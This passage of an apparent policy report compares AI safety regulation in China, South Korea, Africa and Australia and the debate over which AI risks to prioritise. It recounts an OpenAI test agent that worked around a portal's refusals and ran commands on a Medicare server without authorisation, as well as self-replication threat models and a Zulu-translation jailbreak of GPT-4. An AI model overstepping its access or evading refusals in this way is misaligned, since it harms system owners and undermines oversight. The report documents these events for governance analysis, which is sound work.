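In the first three sets, the filing duty applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", which in practice covers almost any chatbot open to the public. The duty depends on a service's influence on people, regardless of what the underlying model can do. The generative AI measures exclude research and internal use, so a model that can design a toxin is exempt if only a company's own chemists use it.

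Some of the rules are specific. Delivery platforms must protect drivers' pay, hours and rest when an algorithm assigns orders, and shops may not use a customer's habits to charge her more than others. Fines under the recommendation measures stop at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), far below the penalties in California or the EU. The CAC's main power is that it can have services suspended or removed. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, it reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products. The campaign's targets included unregistered chatbots and apps that "undress" people in photographs.

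The newest measures concern AI companions. The CAC, the economic planning commission, the industry and public security ministries, and the market regulator published them on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) names users' emotional dependence, cybersecurity and information security as growing problems. Providers must promptly identify risks to users, respond to emergencies, and give users a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. California's companion law is similar. But the Chinese measures also aim to safeguard national security, according to Economic Information Daily's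 *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

That aim is typical of Chinese AI regulation. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of the country's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The specific harms covered by Chinese law therefore include harms to the Communist Party's authority. Researchers comparing risk categories in 2024 were right to treat these separately from harms to people.

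### What a chatbot has to pass

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, spells out the assessment in a 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. The document lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other banned content, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse.

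These pass marks may be adequate for insults and propaganda, where one bad answer does limited damage. They would be far too lax for weapons. If a model refused a question about nerve agents 95% of the time, and each attempt were independent, someone who asked 20 times would get at least one answer with a probability of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The same document does mention advanced AI risk. It tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for people using it to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. This is probably the clearest exception to the pattern that advanced risk appears only in guidance, because companies rely on the document in a compulsory process. But none of the 31 risks corresponds to this warning, and the document sets no pass mark for it, so a company could register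 a chatbot without having tested it for any of these things.

Chinese regulators have legal access that Britain's AISI lacks. Article 19 of the generative AI measures requires a provider under inspection to explain its training data and algorithms and supply technical support. The CAC could start checking for weapons knowledge with fairly little effort by adding questions to a test that companies already take. Testing for loss of control would be harder, because answers to single questions reveal little about what an agent does over several hours of unsupervised work.

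### The framework of 2024 and its revision

China's fullest official description of advanced AI risk is in TC260's non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). According to its official English text, AI could hurt national security by "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A separate entry on AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future" describes systems that acquire outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and attempt "to seize control from humans". Lutnick's mandate for the American testing centre contains nothing as explicit.

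The framework's remedies are much weaker than its descriptions of the risks. A table at the end matches each risk with technical countermeasures. The only one for uncontrollable AI is that AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors should have efficient emergency controls. This would help a power company whose AI system misbehaved, but not a developer whose agent copied itself out of a test environment before any customer had used it. The countermeasure for cyberattacks fits even worse, since it protects a model from tampering, and a criminal can attack a bank with a model that nobody has tampered with. The framework is more practical about weapons. It recommends that developers keep sensitive weapons data out of training, and it also recommends limits on features that people might abuse and better tracing of how customers use a system.

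The framework also recommends that developers test their models regularly, use isolated environments, write detailed reports, and be able to roll a commercial product back to an earlier version. It contains no recommendation to look for self-replication in particular, or to delay a release if developers find it.

Another passage comes close to the European approach. TC260 wanted the state to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", and to require safety protections from design to maintenance. The registration duty would depend on the model itself, but the framework gives no number for the threshold, so it's unclear which models would have to register.

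TC260 and CNCERT-CC, the country's computer emergency response centre, released version 2.0 in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer find that it discusses weapons in more depth and warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities". Terrorists might obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while answering. One proposed remedy, worded almost exactly as in 2024, is to exclude weapons data from training. That does little to address the risk from retrieval, because a model can look up a document that wasn't in its training data.

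Version 2.0 also covers open-source models, which Chinese companies publish in large numbers, and says they make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Its countermeasure is to assess more rigorously how security flaws spread from one model to others. Sheehan and Singer call this countermeasure unsatisfying but consider the acknowledgement of the risk significant.

The revision keeps self-replication in its description of loss of control and adds more practical remedies. It says people should retain the final decision at critical stages, and developers should build in "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. An off switch is useful against an agent that stays on its developer's machines, but it would not stop the copy on a rented server in the hypothetical escape used to test California's law. Someone would also have to keep the agent from getting out.

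SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes two further changes. The advice to developers now covers a system's whole life cycle, and officials are to grade risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use the system, how many use it and how intelligent it is. Officials could therefore treat a sufficiently capable model more strictly even before many people used it, which the CAC's filing rules don't provide for.

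### Speeches, emergencies and the Cybersecurity Law

China's leaders have called in general terms for oversight of AI. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official translation. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and Sheehan and Singer point out that it can refer to anything from extreme risks to political censorship. A speech about AI *anquan* may therefore not be about losing control of AI systems.

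The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 briefly mentions AI among the risks that officials should monitor. Officials responsible for a listed risk can ask for money and drills, but the plan doesn't describe an AI emergency in enough detail for anyone to rehearse one. Five months earlier, TC260 had asked for AI emergency plans and exercises.

The legislature went further when it amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. Article 20 now commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article is binding law, ranking just below the constitution, and is not limited to content, but it places no duties on developers and sets no penalties. China has no general AI law that might do so. The State Council listed a draft of one in its legislative plans for 2023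 and 2024, then left it out in 2025.

In China, therefore, binding law mostly covers specific harms and guidance mostly covers advanced risk, with some overlap. Separate ethics rules, which Latham & Watkins also describe, require organisations to review AI work that may pose ethical risks and to seek expert review for certain high-risk work affecting human behaviour, emotions or health. These reviews can cover research that the generative AI measures leave out. General law also covers some misuse, since making a biological weapon is a crime in China whether or not a chatbot helped. A large gap remains for harm that no person intends. If an agent copied itself to an outside server during a company's internal tests, TC260's framework would describe the event almost exactly, but none of the four sets of measures would clearly require the company to respond.

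Guidance may also turn into law faster in China than elsewhere. Four months after releasing its first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Officials have since put several of those standards into effect, and Sheehan and Singer expect the same system to move quickly on version 2.0. But the finished standards they mention concern labels on AI-generated content, so the first parts of the framework to become compulsory were about a specific harm.

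### The regulator, the committee and the network

The CAC has the legal power, and it guided the work on both frameworks. It doesn't publish how many of its staff can evaluate a frontier model, so outsiders can't compare its capacity with that of AISI or the EU's safety unit. Registration gives its officials regular access to models before the public can use them. It is not publicly known whether they have used this access to look for dangerous capabilities, and a secret programme is possible.

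TC260 relies on outside experts to write standards. Companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0, along with universities and state research bodies. This gives the committee expertise it would struggle to hire, but companies that help write a standard also have a chance to keep it inexpensive to comply with.

The China AI Safety and Development Association represents China in discussions with other governments' AI safety institutes. It is a network, started in February 2025, that includes Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. It has no legal authority over developers and has published no budget or headcount. In practice, a foreign institute that wants to run a joint test would have to work with one of the members.

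The most relevant public testing has come from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it published evaluations of Chinese and foreign models for dangers including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. No model had crossed the laboratory's "red lines", but some had entered its "warning zone". Chinese scientists can therefore run tests similar to AISI's. Sheehan and Singer still judged in October 2025 that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks. The US federal centre also tests Chinese open-weight models.

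### One channel with two names

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, along with a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both statements, which otherwise differ little, though the next exchange was due "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

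The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. Its foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, but kept using "artificial intelligence" itself. The difference in wording should be harmless as long as officials in Beijing remember that Trump's term also covers ordinary AI.

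Deciding what to report is the harder problem. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggests that an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts a hospital. Under Chan's criterion, officials would not have reported the Hugging Face break-in if they had judged the damage too small. Triolo's criterion would have covered a similar break-in at a Chinese company.

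Triolo also says that both governments would first need their own companies to report serious incidents to them. US federal officials can only ask developers for such reports. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. But that rule seems designed mainly for victims of attacks, and a developer whose AI agent broke into someone else's computer might see no reason to report it.

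On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would go well beyond a hotline. A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

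Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear from public accounts whether this meeting counted as the exchange due that month, or whether technical officials met separately.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second statement is considerably narrower, because it could allow a drone to choose its own target in a small clash, which the first would forbid. Udinmwen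 (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a more limited but clearer statement, that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Xi in broader terms as saying the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

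### Real concern or diplomacy

People who doubt such statements can point out that China benefits from them. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Beijing wanted to stop further controls. AI safety is a convenient subject for a friendly summit because cooperation on it sounds responsible and has so far required very little. China also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but did not join the countries whose ministers promised in Seoul to work on risk thresholds.

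The 2024 framework also supports this reading. TC260 wrote that it was implementing China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme, and called for a UN body on AI and a bigger role for developing countries. Its list of safety risks includes "unilateral coercive measures" such as export restrictions, an obvious reference to American chip policy. After version 2.0 came out, an expert quoted by China Daily said the new measures showed China's "openness and willingness to cooperate".

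Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that version 2.0 is aimed mainly at a Chinese audience. It came out during a domestic cybersecurity week, although a UN meeting the following week would have offered a much larger foreign audience. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks, which suggests that the framework is not only for show. Chinese experts have also discussed the extreme risks in Chinese. Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, considered them among the most important additions. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control, according to China Daily (2025).

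An expert's essay on a government website is weaker evidence than the engineering work, because the regulator chooses what to publish there. A government can worry about losing control of AI and also use that worry to get better terms on chips. The Party has an unusually strong reason to dislike any system it can't control. Sheehan and Singer think China currently gives development more weight than risk in both its statements and its actions.

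The grading standard should provide better evidence of how much attention China gives advanced AI risk than another summit would. If TC260 makes a high "level of intelligence" a reason to test for self-replication, and the CAC requires that test for registration, Chinese companies will have to spend money and sometimes delay a product, with very little diplomatic credit in return.

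## African states, South Korea and Australia: outside the main centres of AI development

Most governments have no frontier developer to register, audit or fine, because nearly all the leading companies are in the United States and China. These governments can still make safety duties a condition of selling in their markets, as the EU does, although a company can more easily leave a country of five million people than a bloc of 450 million. They can also set terms as customers, regulate the local banks and hospitals that use AI, and fix the flaws in their own computers. They can try to attract data centres and training runs in the hope of getting more say over them, and seek expertise from abroad, for instance from Britain's AISI, whose help Burnham has offered to other countries.

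None of these options lets officials stop a training run abroad, which is one reason a government may sensibly put other problems first. Suppose a finance ministry has $10 million to spend. Clinics and power lines would bring fairly predictable benefits. A team of model evaluators would reduce advanced AI risk only if it got access to a frontier model, found a danger that bigger institutes had missed, and persuaded a foreign company to act. If each step had a one-in-five chance of success, the plan would work less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008), and most of the benefit would go to people in other countries. This argument is much weaker against cheap measures, such as sending two officials to an international testing network, and it doesn't apply to protecting the country's own systems, because nobody else will do that.

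### Development first in African AI policy

Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined what African governments write and say about AI in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten countries and the African Union, along with the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union. They read every document in full and rated it by hand, because they judged the collection too small and too varied for software to classify reliably.

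All 14 strategies rated high for their emphasis on development. Nigeria, for example, ties AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to become the continent's AI hub. On safety, two strategies rated high, five medium-high, one medium and six low. But "safety" here includes ethics and governance of any kind. The risks discussed in the documents are nearly always about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity or lost jobs.

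Iluobe and Selvan don't count mentions of catastrophe or loss of control, so their results can't be compared with the counts for US federal documents. They group misaligned AI with concentrated power and weakened democratic oversight as "structural" risks, and find little sustained discussion of any of them. In their conclusion, they go further and say that structural risks seemingly get no attention at all. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that Morocco has stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country. They don't include AI help with biological weapons among either structural or near-term risks, so the study is a poor guide to whether officials worry about it.

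The results also depend on the type of document. Ethiopia's strategy rates medium-high on safety, but its leaders' speeches rate low. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies tend to be aspirational, and they left out some speeches because of translation problems. Their sample covers the continent's most engaged governments, since the great majority of African states have no AI strategy.

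There is a serious case for African governments' priorities. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu argued in 2025 that Africa should not be discussing AI while many people lack electricity. Kenya's strategy lists job losses, the power of large platforms, and "data colonialism", in which foreign companies profit from a country's data and give little back. Kenyans have direct experience of AI's labour problems. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that the outsourcing firm Sama had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI. The victims could be identified, Kenyan courts could reach the employer, and a labour ministry could act without anyone's permission.

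Iluobe and Selvan reject the idea that safety is a luxury for richer countries. They argue that disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses have already arrived, and that technology companies help to make safety look like an obstacle to growth. The first point is true, but it supports more work on specific harms, which these governments already discuss more than advanced AI risk. Their better argument for attention to advanced AI risk is that a few governments are writing the international rules now, and that rules and infrastructure are hard to change later. This is a good reason for these governments to seek a role in writing the rules, which costs far less than a national testing programme. Kenya is the only African country in the international network of AI safety institutes.

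African researchers have also identified work that foreign institutes are likely to do badly. In *Assessing the case for Africa-centric AI safety evaluations* (2026), which Iluobe and Selvan cite, Ireri and colleagues found that safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to countries with fragile infrastructure, limited state capacity and many languages. Language alone can make a big difference. Yong, Menghini and Bach got past GPT-4's safeguards 53% of the time by translating harmful requests into Zulu, compared with less than 1% in English (*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, 2023). GPT-4 is long out of date and developers have had time to fix the problem, but someone has to test each new model in Zulu, Hausa or Amharic to find out whether they have. A team in Johannesburg or Addis Ababa could do that better than one in London.

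### South Korea's high threshold and small fines

South Korea has its own AI developers but depends heavily on American models. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has separate rules for particular uses of AI and for powerful models, as the EU's AI Act does.

The rules on uses cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, energy, drinking water, hiring and lending. Companies that provide these systems must manage risks, explain results as far as the technology allows, protect users, keep a person in charge and document what they have done.

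Article 32 sets the safety duties for powerful models. A developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California. The government's decree also lets the ministry set further criteria based on how advanced and risky a system is.

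By the rule of thumb used earlier for the EU, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach this threshold. SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the largest Korean models at the start of 2026, has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for each token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the threshold. Article 32 therefore mainly concerns foreign companies. Around the time the Act took effect, Korean officials said that no model yet met all the criteria. Outside researchers had already estimated that training a few American models, such as xAI's Grok 4, took more than 10²⁶ operations, and more models have probably passed that level since. Developers seldom publish how much computation they used, so the ministry would have to ask them.

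The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users. Large foreign providers without a Korean office must appoint a local representative whom the ministry can contact, and whose duties include submitting the Article 32 results. This requirement is useful for any government whose main AI suppliers are overseas.

The penalties are small, however, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can fine a company for skipping its safety assessment only if the company disobeys an order to correct the failure. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would impose no fines and would investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths. A foreign developer's main reasons to comply in 2026 were therefore its reputation and its wish to stay on good terms with Korean officials.

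### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test in which an AI agent had to find out how much Australia spends on medicines. The agent used an unreleased model that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that Services Australia, a government agency, runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

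The portal rejected some of the agent's requests. The agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed others, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The case closely resembles that of the invented database-cleaning agent.

OpenAI discovered the incident only when it reviewed old test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Stone (2026) works out the company's two delays in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*. Information Age describes the tabled government documents that show the third delay.

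| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's discovery of it | 18 June to 11 August | 54 |
| From the discovery to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 11 August to 10 September | 30 |
| From the email to word reaching the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

A 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's would have shortened the middle stage by 27 days, but only better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia could have shortened the first stage.

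OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia read it for almost 36 hours. The agency's security staff confirmed the flaw, rated the incident's impact "low", told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's counterpart to GCHQ) and took the portal offline on 15 September. Three days later, officials told the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, that the breach had no regulatory implications. Nobody had told the AI Safety Institute. When a member of Gallagher's staff asked about this on 19 September, the agency's security chief replied that the agency had first tried to get the matter "nailed down from a cyber incident perspective". The staff member suggested briefing the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

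The low rating was reasonable given that the agent took mostly aggregate statistics and file names. But a damage assessment does very little to explain why a model ignored a refusal, or to show whether OpenAI's other agents were doing the same elsewhere.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in New York on 24 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that he named three other public bodies whose websites the agents might have visited, including the Institute of Health and Welfare. His deputy, Richard Marles, called those visits "entirely normal". The later timeline includes a failed attempt to get non-public health data, which suggests that at least one of the visits was not entirely normal.

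A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised and said at least five federal and state websites were affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the company's email. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. Its review was using about 7,000 specialised chips and costing more than US$500,000 a day.

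Kwon said staff had treated the breach as "a technical situation" and looked for technical people to tell, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also said OpenAI now monitored its training runs in real time and had just reported a separate break-in to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. The evidence for these improvements comes from OpenAI itself, but if these practices become normal, they will help Australia more than a reporting deadline alone would.

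### Data breach, cyber incident or failure of control

The event probably wasn't a notifiable data breach under Australian law, though newspapers often called it a data breach, as Pearlman (2026) did in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to report a breach of personal information that is likely to cause serious harm, and investigators found no sign that the agent had accessed any personal information. Any duty to report would have fallen on Services Australia, which held the data. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the committee that they could choose whether to tell the authorities about such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

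Criminal law is also a poor fit for the event. Section 478.1 of the Criminal Code punishes unauthorised access to restricted data, but the offender must intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. An AI agent isn't a person, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the access. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

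For the first two weeks, the government handled the matter as an ordinary cyber incident. The description changed when the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet took over. Its *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review, published on the day of Albanese's announcement, refer to a model "undertaking mis-aligned activity" that resulted in a cyber incident. The department asked whether existing offences were adequate, what AI companies should have to report, and who in government should take charge. It brought in the AI Safety Institute along with the cyber agencies.

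The change of description mattered because a failure of control can recur on any server the agent can reach, so the remedy has to involve the developer. Services Australia could deal with a cyber incident by closing the portal, and Gallagher asked it to move the data to a newer and better protected site. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. They include considering compulsory, time-limited reports of misaligned behaviour and a possible crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Prosecutors would then no longer need to find a person who meant the agent to break in.

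The government has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Outsiders therefore can't check Marles's claim that the review found the country's cyber protections were really good. In 2024 the national audit office's *Management of cyber security incidents* found that Services Australia was not well placed to keep operating or recover its systems after a significant incident.

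### Australia's institute and the law planned for 2027

The Australian AI Safety Institute opened in early 2026 inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Its founding tasks were to monitor and test new systems, advise on risk, coordinate work across government and support the country's international commitments, according to InvestorDaily's *Government launches national institute to oversee AI safety*. Bird & Bird's *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute* notes that creating the institute placed no binding duties on companies. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute* reports that Michael Noetel, a researcher at the University of Queensland, wanted the institute to have a leader focused on frontier AI because other parts of government already dealt with current risks.

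In July 2026 the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, said the government's approach had two horizons. The near one covers children's safety, medical devices, workplace surveillance and automated welfare decisions, which existing regulators handle. The far one covers biological risks, mass persuasion, autonomous systems and above all misalignment. Charlton said that neither should crowd out the other, and that the institute was already testing frontier models with technical partners, though it was not a regulator. The institute also had research projects on AI alignment and on what can go wrong when many agents interact.

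Charlton urged his audience to get ahead of cheating and deceptive AI while the behaviour was "still confined to the testing lab". The agent had already entered the Medicare portal in June, but he couldn't have known that because OpenAI didn't know yet.

The National AI Plan of December 2025 set aside only A$29.9 million for the institute, which would pay for about six weeks of OpenAI's review of its own agents. In May another department, Home Affairs, told agencies that they did not need frontier models to protect themselves and should fix long-neglected basics first, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The advice was sound but incomplete. The Medicare portal was an outdated system, but in October several government sites had to go offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language.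 The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, now says that government must use the technology to find such flaws before others do.

Ministers had promised binding AI rules before they heard of the break-in. In July, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced a set of Australian AI standards in *AI in Australia's interests*. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes this as a reversal of the earlier voluntary approach. Much of the package concerned data centres and copyright. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the government's July safety priorities also included shops' use of surveillance to set prices, and automated decisions by federal agencies.

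The November announcement was much more specific about frontier developers. They would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and follow updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties, and officials said the institute would carry out the evaluations. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet defined a frontier company, a serious risk, an incident or "rapidly", or set the penalties. The bill is due in parliament in 2027. At the start of December 2026, an Australian agency that suffered the same break-in would still rely on the developer to report it voluntarily.

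The parliamentary committee's final report recommended more money for the institute. It also proposed that regulators should not be able to penalise a company on the basis of certain information it is required to report, though they could still investigate independently. A developer that expects its own report to be used against it has a strong reason not to look too closely at its logs, and in this case nobody else had found the break-in. That is an argument for the protection, even though it may look lenient towards a company that kept quiet for 30 days. The planned "failure to prevent" offence could also discourage developers from checking their logs unless its drafters allow for that.

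### Borrowed tests and unread emails

In May, Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods, expertise and information about risks. Governments can learn from foreign tests that new models are good at finding flaws in servers and tend to work around refusals, but Services Australia could not have learned from them that an agent was in its portal that morning. Testing before release would not have helped either, since OpenAI hadn't released the model.

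The committee would place evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access". Developers that train abroad could meet the requirement through the network of safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The plan's weakness is that the British and American institutes have no legal right to enter a laboratory. But if a company needed a British evaluation before it could sell to Australians, it would have a commercial reason to let the British institute in. Access to one market of about 28 million people may not be reason enough, but access to several countries with the same rule might be.

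The Korean law shows that a legal duty may give companies little incentive to comply unless they have another reason to do so. Its maximum fine would have paid for roughly one hour of OpenAI's review. Korean officials can still learn from the documents companies must send them, especially if they can compare these with AISI's results, but developers choose what to test and how to describe it.

Even a prompt and honest disclosure helps only if someone competent reads it. Services Australia, which has a round-the-clock security centre and could call on a national signals agency, still took five days to confirm a flaw that OpenAI had described to it. A ministry with two IT staff might leave an emailed disclosure unread for months. For a poor country, paying people to monitor the inbox and repair old servers is probably a better first investment than a laboratory for testing frontier models.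 The same people would protect the country against ordinary criminals, so officials could justify the cost even if they thought the danger of runaway AI was remote.

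## The argument over which AI risks governments should put first

A ministry that can hire ten more people could have them test frontier models, investigate biased hiring software or repair old servers. Researchers disagree about which it should choose, partly because they value different things, but also because they have different views on how public attention works, how much evidence a government needs, and what a given defence protects against.

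### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

In 2023, soon after leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence warning about human extinction, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial to dispute it. People who make such complaints reason that officials, journalists and researchers have limited time and money, so spending some of it on the risk of an AI takeover leaves less for harms that have already happened.

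Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and report that critics would rather spend the resources devoted to that risk on problems such as the power of large technology companies and the AI-supported policing of vulnerable groups. Some critics add that talk of extinction suits the companies because they would rather discuss a speculative danger than answer for harms happening now.

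This argument depends on several causal claims, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions one at a time. For example, critics say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made more people worry about extinction. The paper gives more weight to the critics' claim that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract lawmakers, though executives can do that without mentioning extinction.

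The best experimental evidence comes from two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025). Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

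Reading the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The third experiment, the largest with 4,800 people, found a rise of 0.11 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the second experiment's looks unlikely.

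This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, at least while they are taking a survey. It is much weaker evidence about how ministries divide their attention. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a specialist assigned to test AI models for self-replication can't also audit a benefits system that week. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

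*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, concluding that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

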